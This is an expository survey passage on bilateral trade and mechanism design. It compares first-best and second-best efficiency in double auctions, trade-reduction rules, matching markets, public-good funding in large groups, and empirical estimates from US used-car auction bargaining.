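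### What the ratios tell a designer who knows the prior

A guarantee that covers all priors is most useful before anyone has good estimates of the traders' values. For example, because the second-best rule secures at least half of the expected first-best gains, perfect information could at most double the expected gains of traders who already use that rule.

A designer who knows the prior can calculate the ratio directly, and it is usually well above one half. For example, it is 85% when both values are exponential with the same mean. The designer should choose the rule that does best under this prior, regardless of the worst case.

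Ranking procedures by their worst cases can lead to the wrong choice. Random offers rank above fixed prices by this measure because only random offers guarantee a constant share of gains. But if the seller's value is uniform on [0,1] and the buyer's on [1,2], a fixed price of 1 secures all first-best gains. Random offers secure only 87.5%, because sellers ask more than 1 and buyers offer less than 1, so some offers are refused.

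A market with a low ratio can also have a small loss. The prior above with k = 1 and c = 2/99 has a ratio of 71%, compared with 84% for uniform values on the same range. Its first-best gains are only 0.028, so the expected loss is 0.008 per pair of traders, compared with 0.026 for the uniform prior. McAfee finds the same pattern for exponential values, where the proportional loss grows and the total gains shrink as sellers' values rise relative to buyers'. A designer with limited resources should therefore compare losses in money before deciding which market to improve.

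Each guarantee also depends on somebody having the right information. The guarantee of one half applies to the rule calculated from the true priors. A rule based on wrong estimates may run a deficit or give traders a reason to misreport. The guarantee for random offers requires each trader to know the other's prior. Fixed prices require less information. Lin and colleagues, citing earlier work by Cai and Wu, note that a designer who knows only one side's prior can still guarantee 73.8% of first-best welfare with a suitably randomised price.

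## Designing for many buyers and sellers

The losses measured so far arise between one buyer and one seller who can trade only with each other. Competition reduces these losses quickly because other traders' values limit how far anyone can move the price.

For example, four buyers each want one unit of a good, which they value at 9, 8, 7 and 6. Four sellers each own one identical unit, which they value at 2, 3, 6 and 9. Pairing the highest buyer with the lowest seller, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on, gives gains of 7, 5 and 1 from the first three pairs, while the fourth pair would lose 3. First-best gains are therefore 13, from the first three trades, and any price between 6 and 7 clears the market.

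Under VCG payments, each of the three buyers pays 6, because without that buyer the unit would go to somebody who values it at 6. Each of the three sellers receives 7, because without that seller's unit the buyer with value 7 would get nothing. The mechanism loses 1 on each trade, which is the width of the range of market-clearing prices. With one buyer and one seller, it would lose the whole gain from trade, b − s.

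In the uniform example with m buyers and m sellers, this range narrows as m grows. The 2m values divide [0,1] into 2m + 1 intervals with the same average length, and the market-clearing prices fill the middle one. The mechanism therefore loses 1/(2m + 1) per trade on average. Half of the buyers trade on average, so

average VCG deficit = m/(2(2m + 1))

first-best gains = m²/(2(2m + 1))

With m buyers and m sellers, the expected gains from trade and the expected deficit both equal 1/6 when m is 1, as before. A buyer with value 0 and a seller with value 1 still expect no gain, so by the VCG test this deficit is the smallest subsidy that makes the first best possible. The first best is impossible without a subsidy for every m, but the subsidy needed is only 1/m of the gains, or 2% with 50 traders on each side.

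### The second best with many traders

Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, derive the second-best rule for any number of buyers and sellers. The budget inequality has the same form, but now sums virtual values and virtual costs over all traders. The designer gives each buyer the score φ_a(b) and each seller the score ψ_a(s), and assigns the units to the traders with the highest scores. The optimal a is the smallest that avoids an expected deficit for the whole market.

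With uniform values, this amounts to subtracting a/(1 + a) from every buyer's value and carrying out all trades that are still worthwhile at the reduced values. The required gap is 1/4 for one pair, as before, and falls to 0.184 with two traders on each side and 0.076 with six. With six, the second best reaches 99.31% of first-best gains.

The loss falls faster than the gap because a smaller gap excludes fewer traders, and the trades it excludes are worth less, since their gains are smaller than the gap. The loss per trader is therefore roughly proportional to the square of the gap. Gresik and Satterthwaite prove that, for all priors with smooth densities and increasing φ and ψ, the share of first-best gains lost is at most proportional to (ln m)/m². They suspected that the logarithm was unnecessary.

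A fixed price improves much more slowly as the market grows. At a price of 1/2, the number of willing buyers rarely equals the number of willing sellers, so some traders on the longer side must drop out at random, regardless of how much they would have gained. The typical mismatch grows like √m and the number of trades like m, so the share of gains lost falls only like 1/√m.

### Double auctions

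In a double auction, buyers and sellers submit sealed offers, and any trades take place at a single price that balances supply and demand. *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) studies a version with m buyers and m sellers. The operator lists all 2m offers from lowest to highest and sets the price equal to the offer in position m + 1. Buyers who bid at least this price trade with sellers who ask less.

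With honest offers, the price in the market above would be 7. A seller who trades has asked less than the price and cannot affect it, so honesty is a dominant strategy for sellers. A buyer can sometimes lower the price by bidding less than their value. For example, the buyer with value 7 could bid just above 6 and still get a unit.

Competition makes this kind of understatement less rewarding and riskier. Suppose values are uniform, everyone else is honest, and a buyer considers lowering a bid from 0.50 to 0.49. With one seller and no rival buyers, the buyer saves 0.01 about 50% of the time and loses the unit 1% of the time. With six traders on each side, the buyer saves 0.01 only 23% of the time, because someone else's offer usually sets the price. The risk of losing the unit rises to almost 3%, because more rival offers lie just below 0.50.

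If all values have the same distribution F with density f, the best bid p against honest traders falls short of the buyer's value by F(p)/(m·f(p)). With uniform values the best bid is m/(m + 1) times the value, and buyers also bid this in equilibrium. With six traders on each side, a buyer with value 0.7 bids 0.6. The resulting losses are close to those of the second best:

| Traders on each side | Second best: gains lost | Buyer's bid double auction: gains lost | Fixed price of 1/2: gains lost |
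|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 7.4% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 0.69% | 0.75% | 16.1% |
| 12 | 0.17% | 0.18% | 12.6% |

As the market grows, the losses in the second and third columns both approach 1/(4m²), so doubling the number of traders cuts the loss by about three-quarters.

For general priors, Satterthwaite and Williams prove that the difference between a buyer's value and bid is at most proportional to 1/m. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, study a model in which both sides can influence the price. They show that in any equilibrium traders misreport by at most an amount proportional to 1/m, and that the resulting inefficiency is at most proportional to 1/m². Since the second best cannot do worse than a feasible auction, the bound on inefficiency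 also supports Gresik and Satterthwaite's conjecture about the logarithm.

Having more traders also reduces the problem of multiple equilibria. Split-the-difference bidding between two traders has many inefficient equilibria in which both treat some number as the going price. Satterthwaite and Williams show that these disappear with two or more traders on each side, because a buyer who ties with others at the going price would bid slightly more to be sure of a unit. There is still an equilibrium with no trade, in which all buyers bid 0 and all sellers ask 1.

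The second-best rule depends on the priors, but the operator of a double auction does not need to know them. Even a designer who knows the priors gains little by using the more complicated second-best rule. In *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, Satterthwaite and Williams compare mechanisms by the largest share of gains they can lose over a range of priors. They prove that no mechanism satisfying the incentive, participation and average budget constraints makes this worst-case loss vanish faster than the double auction does as the market grows. In their calculations for two, four and eight traders on each side, the double auction loses at most slightly more than the second best.

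All these convergence results assume independent values, risk-neutral traders and one unit per trader. Gresik and Satterthwaite found it hard to think of a market that fully fits this description.

### Trade reduction

Buyers in a double auction still have to work out how much to understate their values. McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, makes honesty a dominant strategy for both sides by sometimes giving up one trade. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, describe the rule as follows:

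1. Rank the buyers from highest to lowest bid and the sellers from lowest to highest ask.
2. Find the last pair in which the bid is at least as high as the ask. Call its position k.
3. Take the next pair, in position k + 1, and calculate the midpoint between its bid and its ask. This is the candidate price.
4. If the candidate price lies between the ask and the bid of pair k, let all k pairs trade at it.
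5. If it does not, or if there is no further pair, drop pair k. The other k − 1 buyers each pay the bid of buyer k, and the other k − 1 sellers each receive the ask of seller k.

In the market with buyers at 9, 8, 7 and 6 and sellers at 2, 3, 6 and 9, the third pair is the last that can gain from trading. The fourth pair gives a candidate price of (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5. This is more than the third buyer would pay, so the third pair does not trade. The buyers with values 9 and 8 pay 7 each, and the sellers with values 2 and 3 receive 6 each. Their trades create gains of 7 + 5 = 12 out of a possible 13. The traders keep 10 of the 12, and the operator keeps the other 2.

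If the fourth seller's value were 7 instead of 9, the candidate price would be 6.5. All three pairs would then trade at this price, with no loss and no surplus.

Nobody in this market can gain by misreporting. The buyer with value 9 pays 7 for any bid that stays in the top two, and gets nothing by bidding less than 7. The excluded buyer with value 7 could get a unit by bidding 7.6, which would make the candidate price acceptable, but would pay 7.5. The excluded seller could get into the top two by asking 2.5, but would receive only 3 for a unit worth 6.

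The rule drops only the least valuable of the k worthwhile trades, so it never loses more than 1/k of the gains, whatever the priors. When k is 1, this bound guarantees nothing, and a lone buyer and seller would never trade. In large markets with evenly spread values, the dropped trade is worth on the order of 1/m. The share of total gains lost is then on the order of 1/m², while the operator's margin on the remaining trades takes a share on the order of 1/m.

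However, the operator's share can be very large. Suppose that nine buyers have value 100 and one has value 99, while nine sellers have value 0 and one has value 1. There is no eleventh pair, so nine pairs trade, with buyers paying 99 and sellers receiving 1. The trades create gains of 900 out of a possible 998, but the operator keeps 882 of the 900.

Segal-Halevi and colleagues balance the budget exactly by using one price, the lower of buyer k's bid and seller k + 1's ask. If the ask is lower, all k pairs trade. Otherwise buyer k drops out, and a lottery excludes one of the k sellers. Honesty remains a dominant strategy. In the example with ten pairs, the traders' expected gains rise from 18 to 899.

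The lottery may exclude a seller with a low value, which reduces the gains from trade. In the four-pair market, the price would be 7, and each of the sellers with values 2, 3 and 6 would have a two-thirds chance of trading. Expected gains would be 9.67, slightly less than the 10 that traders keep under McAfee's rule. A single price is therefore most useful when the operator's margin would otherwise be large.

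### Replicated partnerships

When partners share an asset, adding more partners can make the first best exactly feasible. Cramton and colleagues prove that any partnership can reach it if the partnership is copied enough times, with each copy adding partners who have the same pattern of shares and the same distribution of values.

An owner and a non-owner cannot reach the first best. Copying this pair once gives four partners, two with half of the asset each and two with nothing. For four partners with uniform values, the earlier condition requires the sum of the shares, each raised to the power 4/3, to be at most 4/5. Here the sum is 2 × (1/2)^(4/3) ≈ 0.794, so two traders on each side are enough to reach the first best.

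With six traders on each side, Gresik and Satterthwaite's market still falls 0.69% short of the first-best gains from trade. Partnerships differ because each partner may want the whole asset. An owner of one half may therefore end up buying or selling and has the mixed incentives described earlier, unlike a seller who has one unit and never wants a second.

### Markets where only some pairs can trade

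A market can have many traders and still have little competition. Some buyers may live too far from most sellers, or need a part that only one supplier makes. In the extreme case, each buyer can trade with only one seller. With a hundred such pairs and uniformly distributed values, the second best achieves only 84% of first-best gains, the same share as with one pair.

In a matching market, each buyer wants one item, each seller has one, and a list specifies which pairs can trade. Other restrictions, such as a limit on the total number of trades, are allowed provided that cancelling trades never violates them. The first best is the permitted set of trades with the highest total gains. Competition for partners could in principle lower the guarantee of one half that holds for a single pair, since each report now affects who trades with whom.

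In September 2026, Bei and colleagues proved that the guarantee of one half holds in all such markets when values are independent. No higher share is possible, because a single pair is a matching market. Their designer starts from the first-best trades for the reported values and cancels some of them, which is always allowed. A buyer's rank is the fraction of the prior with higher values, and a seller's rank is the fraction with lower values. A trade goes ahead only if it would still be a first-best trade after both ranks had worsened by certain random factors. The two factors move in opposite directions, so a stricter test for the buyer comes with a more lenient one for the seller. For any multiplier λ on the budget, the remaining trades give a Lagrangian of at least half of first-best gains.

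Liu and colleagues reached the same guarantee by reducing the matching problem to the bilateral one. Suppose a buyer with value b can buy from seller A or seller B, and B reports a value of 0.5. In the first best, the buyer trades with A when A's value is below both 0.5 and b. A buyer with value 0.3 therefore trades with A only if A's value is below 0.3, and a buyer with value 0.8 only if it is below 0.5. Given the other reports, each pair faces a bilateral problem with a cap on the seller's value, and the cap never falls as b rises.

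Using a separate bilateral rule for each cap could remove the incentive to report honestly. A buyer who reports a higher value may face a higher cap, and the rule for that cap might offer less trade with the same seller. Liu and colleagues avoid this with a greedy construction like the one used for the bilateral theorem. Because it uses no more trade than necessary, a higher cap never reduces the chance of trade. Buyers with lower values face lower caps, so the rents that their trades create for others are no larger than the bilateral bound allows. Adding up the bounds for all pairs gives the same share for the whole market.

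The reduction uses one multiplier and one budget for the whole market, so trades that bring in money can subsidize others. The better guarantees for restricted priors also carry over. For example, the second best achieves at least 72.5% of first-best gains if every buyer's hazard rate is monotone.

### What a small subsidy guarantees

Bei and colleagues also calculate the exact guarantee when an outsider covers an expected deficit of up to a fraction δ of first-best gains. It is the lowest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

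g(λ) + λδ, where g(λ) = (1 + λ)/∫ [u(1 − u)]^(−a) du, for u from 0 to 1,

and a = λ/(1 + λ) as before. As λ grows, g(λ) falls from 1 towards 1/2, which gives the guarantee of one half when δ is 0. With a subsidy of 1%, the lowest value is near λ = 4, where g is about 0.526 and λδ is 0.04. The guarantee is therefore about 56.6%. A subsidy of 10% raises it to about 73.5%, but guaranteeing the first best takes a subsidy as large as the first-best gains themselves.

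The first few units of outside money therefore improve the worst case the most. The effect can be much smaller under a particular prior. Under the uniform prior, for example, a small subsidy increases the gains by only half its amount.

### Agents with several private values

In a matching market, each agent has one private number, but a traveller may value a week in a beach house differently from a week in a city flat, and a host with two properties has a separate cost for each. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) extended the guarantee of one half to such markets. An agent's values for different trades may be correlated in any way, but they must be independent of other agents' values. An agent's value for several trades is the sum of its values for each. The rules may again exclude any combinations of trades, as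 long as cancelling trades is always allowed.

Earlier proofs relied on the fact that a buyer with a higher value must trade more often. With several values per agent, there is no single order from low to high, and the second-best mechanism can be too complicated to describe. Bergemann and colleagues therefore use Lagrangian bounds like those for one buyer-seller pair, but with multipliers on the incentive and participation constraints as well as on the budget. They prove that every such bound is at least half of first-best gains. The lowest bound equals the second-best gains, so these are also at least half of first-best gains.

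The proof recovers true values from virtual ones. In the one-value case, a buyer's value b equals the average virtual value of all buyers with values at least as high. For uniform values and b = 0.6, these virtual values run from 0.2 to 1 and average 0.6. With several values, Bergemann and colleagues replace this average with a random process that starts at the agent's true type and jumps between types until it stops at a random time. The expected virtual value at the stopping point equals the agent's true value.

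The longer a clock runs, the further the distribution of final types can move from the prior, and the weaker the bound becomes. With independent clocks for buyers and sellers, one could prove only that first-best gains are at most 1 + λ times the bound, which is of little use when λ is large. Bergemann and colleagues instead pair a long clock for buyers with a short one for sellers, which brings the factor below 2. The calculation involves the same integral as g(λ). In larger markets, all buyers share one clock and all sellers share the other, so the factor does not grow with the number of agents.

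This argument proves that a good mechanism exists but does not describe it, and the mechanism need only satisfy Bayesian incentive compatibility and interim participation. Guarantees under stricter conditions are lower. Bei and colleagues show that a known mechanism secures at least one-quarter of first-best gains when one buyer wants a single item from several sellers and has independent values for the items. According to Bergemann and colleagues, that result holds for dominant strategies and ex post participation.

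## Deciding on a shared project

Competition makes large markets nearly efficient, but a shared project usually gets harder to finance as the group grows, because everybody benefits whoever pays. Suppose n people are considering a project that costs c, and person i values it at v_i. Once the project exists, the group cannot keep anyone from using it. Anyone may refuse to take part, in which case the project is not built and nobody pays. The first best is to build the project exactly when the values add up to at least c.

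### Two people

Suppose two people have independent values, uniform on [0,1], for a project that costs 1. Under the first best they build half of the time, so the expected cost is 1/2. When they build, each person's VCG payment is the cost minus the other's value, so together they pay 2 − v_1 − v_2. The two values add up to 4/3 on average in these cases, so the payments average 2/3. Since they build half of the time, expected revenue is 1/3. The expected shortfall of 1/6 is the smallest subsidy that makes the first best possible.

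Krishna and Perry show that a shortfall arises in groups of any size if values can be as low as zero. A person pays only if the project would not go ahead without them, and the payment is their own value minus the project's total net gain. If only one payer deducted the net gain, total payments would at most equal the cost. Because every payer deducts it, total payments are usually less than the cost.

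The subsidy is the same as in the uniform bilateral-trade example because the two problems are identical. Let s = 1 − v_1 and b = v_2. If person 2 contributes p, person 1 contributes 1 − p and gains

v_1 − (1 − p) = p − s

Person 2 gains b − p, and together they gain v_1 + v_2 − 1 = b − s. Person 1 is therefore in the position of a seller whose value is the part of the cost that v_1 does not cover. The second-best rule for trade, b ≥ s + 1/4, becomes

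v_1 + v_2 ≥ 5/4

As in trade, this secures 84% of first-best gains.

The trading procedures carry over too. A fixed price of 1/2 becomes an equal split of the cost, and the project goes ahead only if both people accept it. Split-the-difference bidding becomes a pledge drive. The project goes ahead if the pledges cover the cost, and each person gets back half of any excess. In the linear equilibrium, a person with value v pledges 2v/3 + 1/12. People with values of 0.7 and 0.6 pledge 0.55 and 0.48, so they build, and each gets back just under 0.02.

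### The rule for larger groups

With more people, the budget inequality compares the sum of everybody's virtual values with the cost. If q is the probability of building, given all the values, it reads

E[(φ_1(v_1) + … + φ_n(v_n) − c)·q] ≥ 0

Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, derives this condition and solves for the second best with the same Lagrangian as in bilateral trade. When virtual values are increasing, the group should build if

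Σ_i [v_i − a(1 − F_i(v_i))/f_i(v_i)] ≥ c

where a is again the smallest number between 0 and 1 that avoids an expected deficit. Güth and Hellwig introduced this second-best mechanism in 1986, according to Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*.

For uniform values on [0,1], the group builds when the total value is at least (c + na)/(1 + a). With two people, a cost of 1 and a = 1/3, the threshold is again 5/4. The budget inequality requires that, in the cases where the group builds, the average value per person be at least 1/2 plus half the cost per head.

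Now suppose the cost is 1/4 per head, so the project costs 1 for four people and 25 for a hundred. The average value when the group builds must then be at least 5/8. A single person meets this requirement under the first best, since values above 1/4 average exactly 5/8. But in a large group the average value is nearly always close to 1/2. That is twice the cost per head but too low to satisfy the budget inequality, so the group can build only when its members have unusually high values.

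| People | Probability of building, first best | Probability of building, second best | Share of first-best gains secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 63% | 91% |
| 4 | 96% | 46% | 69% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 21% | 32% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 7% | 10% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.002% | 0.003% |

### Why large groups stop building

Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, and Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that this collapse is general. If values are independent and the cost per head stays above the lowest possible value, the probability of building goes to zero as the group grows, under every mechanism that is Bayesian incentive compatible, satisfies interim participation and runs no deficit on average. Mailath and Postlewaite contrast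 this result with the "Coase Theorem", according to which people who must all agree will reach the efficient outcome.

The proof starts from a fact used in the previous section: any value equals the average virtual value of all types with values at least as high. For the lowest possible value, v_min, this average covers every type, so

E[φ(v)] = v_min

This makes sense if the group builds the project no matter what values people report. Everybody can then claim the lowest value, v_min, without risking the project, so nobody will pay more than that.

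Suppose for simplicity that all n values have the same distribution, and let M be the average of the group's n virtual values. Let d be the amount by which the cost per head exceeds v_min. Dividing the budget inequality by n and rearranging gives

E[(M − v_min)·q] ≥ d·Pr(build)

The left side can be large only if the group builds mainly when M is well above v_min. But M is an average of n independent numbers with mean v_min, so its standard deviation is only σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one virtual value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most (σ/√n)·√Pr(build). It follows that

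Pr(build) ≤ σ²/(d²n)

In the uniform example, σ² is 1/3 and d is 1/4, so the bound is 16/(3n), or about 5% for a hundred people. The argument doesn't depend on the project's average value, so the probability of building goes to zero even if building is almost surely efficient.

Published upper bounds on the probability fall at different rates. Xi and Xie report that Mailath and Postlewaite's bound falls like n^(−1/4), and they improve it to n^(−1/2). Norman's proof, which assumes bounded values, gives a bound of order 1/n. In the uniform example, the true probability falls much faster than these bounds.

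A subsidy large enough to restore the first best would have to cover nearly the whole cost of the project. Dearden (1997), in *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations*, notes that in a large group the subsidy must equal the cost minus the sum of everyone's lowest possible value. In the uniform example, that is the whole cost.

Rob's title refers to a plant that must compensate its neighbours for pollution. Each neighbour can veto the plant, and only that neighbour knows how much it harms them. If the harm to each neighbour is uniform on [0,1] and the plant earns 0.75 per neighbour, we can treat 1 minus the harm as the neighbour's value, which gives the same problem as the project with a cost of 1/4 per head. With a hundred neighbours, the second best therefore lets the plant operate in about one in 60,000 cases, although its earnings per neighbour exceed the average harm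 of 0.5.

### Shutting out those who do not pay

The theorem applies to projects that everyone can use once they exist. If the group can exclude people, as with a toll road, a park or cable television, a person who understates their value risks losing access. Norman shows that the possibility of exclusion changes the result for large groups.

Suppose the group charges a fee p and admits only those who pay. The fee raises p(1 − F(p)) per head on average. Let R be the most that any fee can raise per head. Norman proves that the second-best probability of building goes to one if the cost per head is below R and to zero if it is above R. For uniform values, p(1 − p) is highest at p = 1/2, so R is 1/4. In the example with a cost of 1/4 per head, the cost therefore equals R, a case Norman's theorems do not cover.

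If the cost is 0.2 per head instead, a fee of 0.28 covers it, and 72% of people pay. The group gains 0.26 per head out of a possible 0.30. If it could not exclude people who don't pay, it would almost never build the project.

In a group of finite size, the designer should set the fee slightly higher in case fewer people than expected accept it. With a thousand people, a cost of 200 and a fee of 0.30, the project goes ahead if at least 667 people accept. This happens about 99% of the time, and the scheme secures about 84% of first-best gains. As with a fixed price in trade, honesty is a dominant strategy, nobody regrets taking part, and there is never a deficit.

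Norman proves that as the group grows, the gains per person from the best fixed fee get arbitrarily close to the second best. A more elaborate mechanism could try to charge people with higher values more, but in a large group each person's report hardly affects whether the project is built. People who understate their value therefore risk losing only access, which they can keep by claiming a value just above the threshold.

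Exclusion is still wasteful, because admitting one more person would cost nothing. The waste is larger if a profit-maximising owner sets the fee. In the example, the owner would charge 0.5 and shut out half the group, and gains would fall to 0.175 per head. In a large group, such an owner builds a fixed-size project in the same cases as the second best, but charges too much. Norman finds that if the size can vary, the owner generally also builds too little.

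Exclusion also has to be credible. Norman points out that once people have paid, a planner who cares about total value will want to admit everyone. If people expect this, they have no reason to pay, and the outcome is the same as without exclusion.

### Costs that do not grow with the group

The assumption that costs grow as fast as the number of participants suits a water main that must pass every house, but not a broadcast or a flood warning. Hellwig's *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants* (2003) studies costs and individual benefits that do not depend on the number of participants. If the efficient size of the project stays bounded as the group grows, second-best provision approaches the first best. If the efficient size grows without limit and benefits and costs have constant elasticities, the second-best project also becomes large, but it shrinks relative to the first best.

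Norman explains the positive result by comparing how fast two quantities fall as the number of people, n, grows. If the project's cost is fixed, the contribution needed from each person falls like 1/n. The chance that one person's report decides whether the project goes ahead can fall as slowly as 1/√n, and people will pay in proportion to this chance. The group can therefore raise an amount of order √n, which exceeds the fixed cost when n is large enough.

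Xi and Xie prove that whether a large group of n people can fund a project depends on whether its cost grows faster or slower than √n. When values are independent and identically distributed, no mechanism with dominant strategies and ex post participation can raise more than an amount of order √n. For uniform values, the maximum in a large group is about 0.23√n, which is 2.3 from a hundred people and 23 from ten thousand, whose total value averages 5,000. If the cost grows faster than √n, the probability of building goes to zero.

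A simple mechanism works if the cost grows more slowly than √n by a factor of some positive power of n. The group builds unless the total of the reported values falls short of its expected value by more than a set allowance. If it builds, each person pays the lowest value they could have reported without stopping the project, given the other reports. For most people this is zero. The allowance must grow faster than √n, so that the group nearly always builds, but more slowly than √(n log n), so that enough people's reports are decisive for their payments to cover the cost.

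For example, suppose ten thousand people with uniform values consider a project that costs 5, and the allowance is 49. They build if the reported values add up to at least 4,951, which happens about 96% of the time. Total payments average about 5.5, which covers the expected cost of 4.8. The VCG mechanism would almost always build, and so would collect almost nothing. The designer gives up about 4% of the gains to make people's reports matter, and must reject a project that costs 5 even when people value it at 4,900 in total.

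The designer needs to know the whole distribution of values to use the second-best rule but not to use this mechanism, for which the average is enough when all values have the same distribution. However, the budget balances only on average and only once the group is large enough.

### Neighbours with related information

People's values are often correlated. If scientists discover that a pollutant is dangerous, for example, many people raise their estimates of the harm. The side bets described earlier exploit this correlation but may require people to pay large sums. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) therefore considers only mechanisms in which the neighbours never pay.

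In the simplest version, the plant does each neighbour harm of either 0 or 1. The probability of harm is the same for everyone, but nobody knows it. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that there are ten neighbours and revenue of 6. The plant should operate if it harms at most six people. The following payments achieve this:

- Neighbours who report harm receive 2.1 each if all ten report it, and nothing otherwise.
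- Neighbours who report no harm receive 0.21 each if all ten report none, and nothing otherwise.

A harmed neighbour believes there is a 2/11 chance that the other nine are all harmed, and so expects to receive 0.38. This exactly offsets the expected harm, since the neighbour believes the plant will operate with probability 0.38. An unharmed neighbour puts the chance that the other nine are all harmed at only 1/55, so a false claim would bring an expected 0.04, which the second payment matches. Expected payments total 2.1, well below the expected revenue of 3.8.

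As the number of neighbours grows, an unharmed person thinks it less and less likely, relative to a harmed person, that everybody else is harmed, so the extra cost of honesty disappears. Pesendorfer proves that with finitely many levels of harm, the first best is feasible in all sufficiently large groups if, for each level, there is some state of the world in which everybody suffers it. If instead the share of harmed people could never exceed 80%, for example, part of the extra cost would remain.

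The budget balances only on average, which is a serious weakness here. When all ten neighbours report harm, the plant stays closed and earns nothing, but its operator still owes them 21. Under exact budget balance, Pesendorfer finds only that the probability of operating stays positive in large groups.

*Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) studies a project whose value to everyone depends on a common shock. In many such cases, side bets achieve efficiency while satisfying interim participation and balancing the budget on average. It is an open question whether any mechanism can also balance the budget exactly.

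### Deciding without unanimous consent

The analysis so far assumes that one refusal stops the project. In a town or a housing association, rejecting a proposed agreement may instead lead to a vote. In *Public goods, participation constraints, and democracy*, Grüner and Koriyama (2012) assume that refusal leads to a majority vote with equal cost shares. They show that efficient mechanisms acceptable to every type may then exist.

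Suppose three people have uniform values and the project costs 1.5. If refusal means no project, the first best requires a subsidy of 0.34, more than the first-best gains of 0.20. If refusal instead leads to a vote in which each person pays 0.5 when the project wins, the required subsidy falls to about 0.01. A person with a low value can no longer be sure of avoiding payment by refusing, because the other two may outvote them. The vote alone achieves 92% of first-best gains.

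In a large group with uniform values and a cost of 1/4 per head, a majority will nearly always approve a project funded by an equal tax, because about three-quarters of the people gain from it. Dearden, drawing on Mailath and Postlewaite, warns that majority rule must extract "an extreme rent" from the minority. The loss is extreme for the worst-off people, who do not value the project at all and lose the full 0.25, but the total loss is modest in this example. Among a hundred people, about 25 lose 0.125 each on average, or 3.1 in total, and the net gain to the whole group is 25.

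When participation is compulsory, requiring dominant strategies is also much less of a drawback in large groups. Hellwig (2021) considers mechanisms that treat everyone alike and keep people honest whatever the distribution of the common shock. With more than two people, no such mechanism can achieve the first best with exact budget balance, even without participation constraints. But the surplus from a VCG mechanism approaches zero as the group grows, and in the limit people have no reason to lie if they split the cost equally.

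Groups of people might still coordinate their reports. Bierbrauer and Hellwig require that no coalition can block the outcome, whatever people believe about one another, and find that this requirement justifies voting in a large economy.

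## Comparing real bargaining with the two benchmarks

When real traders miss some of the gains from trade, the loss has two parts. The first is the gap between the first best and the second best, which comes from private information and can't be closed by any procedure without a subsidy. The second is the gap between the second best and the actual outcome. It comes from the procedure or how people use it, so a better procedure might recover some of it. In the uniform example, a fixed price of 1/2 loses 0.042 per pair compared with the first best. Of this, 0.026 is unavoidable without a subsidy and 0.016 comes from using a fixed price.

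Measuring the two parts in a real market requires knowing how buyers' and sellers' values are distributed. Most records show only prices and failed negotiations, and a negotiation may fail because the seller values the object more than the buyer does. Larsen found a market whose rules reveal much more about these values.

### Inferring values from used-car auctions

About 15 million used cars pass through US wholesale auction houses each year. The seller, who may be a dealer or a large owner such as a bank or rental company, sets a secret reserve price. Dealers then bid in an ascending auction. If the highest bid is below the reserve price and the bidder wants to continue, the auction house phones the seller, who can accept the bid, walk away or make a counteroffer. The two sides take turns until one accepts or quits. Larsen obtained records of about 265,000 attempted sales at six auction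 houses between 2007 and 2010, including the offers made by phone. Dealers were the sellers in about half, and three-quarters of those ended with the seller's first response, but one went on for ten rounds and ended in a sale at $2,600 above the highest bid.

The distribution of buyers' values can be inferred from auction prices. Bidders have no reason to drop out before the price reaches their value or to stay in afterwards, so the auction stops at the second-highest value. With two bidders, the final price exceeds some amount v only if both bidders' values do. If this happens in half of auctions, about 71% of bidders must have values above v, because 0.71² is about 0.5. Larsen uses the corresponding formula for larger numbers of bidders.

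The phone call reveals something about the seller's value. A seller who accepts a bid of p values the car at p or less, and one who walks away values it at p or more. If bids are independent of sellers' values, it follows that

share of sellers who accept p ≤ F_S(p) ≤ 1 − share of sellers who walk away from p

Sellers who make a counteroffer could have values on either side of p, so they widen the range. For bids $1,000 below the amount predicted from the car's features, Larsen estimates that between 56% and 80% of sellers value the car at less than the bid. The secret reserve prices provide another limit, since no seller sets a reserve below their value.

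A high bid may also mean that the car is unusually good, so Larsen removes the effects of make, model, age, mileage and other recorded features from the reserve price and the bids. Traders can also see features that the records omit, which raise or lower both prices. Larsen estimates the effect of these unrecorded features from how the two prices move together.

First-best gains are easy to calculate from the two distributions, but the second best takes more work because the auction changes what the traders know. The seller learns that the buyer's value is above the highest bid, and the buyer learns that the reserve price is also above that bid. Larsen solved for the best trading rule at each possible highest bid, and repeated this with unequal welfare weights to trace Williams's frontier. Since the sellers' distribution is known only within bounds, Larsen also searched for the highest and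 lowest results that these bounds allow. All these calculations would take a single computer about a year.

By the revelation principle, any equilibrium can be described by a rule that determines whether a buyer and seller trade, given their values. Larsen estimated this rule from how often negotiations succeeded at each combination of reserve price and highest bid, so estimating the actual outcome did not require a model of the dealers' strategies.

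### How much used-car traders lose

For cars sold by dealers, Larsen estimates the following averages per negotiation:

| | Expected gains | Probability of trade |
|---|---|---|
| First best | $2,442–5,045 | 82–87% |
| Second best | $2,397–5,029 | 70–83% |
| Seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | $2,344–4,999 | 63–80% |
| Buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | $1,776–4,332 | 27–61% |
| Actual bargaining | $1,993–3,933 | 65% |

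The ranges are wide because the sellers' values are uncertain, but the differences between the rows are clearer when every row uses the same distribution. The second best then falls short of the first best by only $9–59, and actual bargaining falls short of the second best by $377–1,123. Private information alone therefore eliminates at most 2.4% of first-best gains, compared with 16% in the uniform example, and accounts for at most about one-seventh of the total loss. For comparison, these cars tend to sell for $6,000 to $10,000, and auction fees are about $300 per car (Larsen 2019, *The losses from failed negotiations*).

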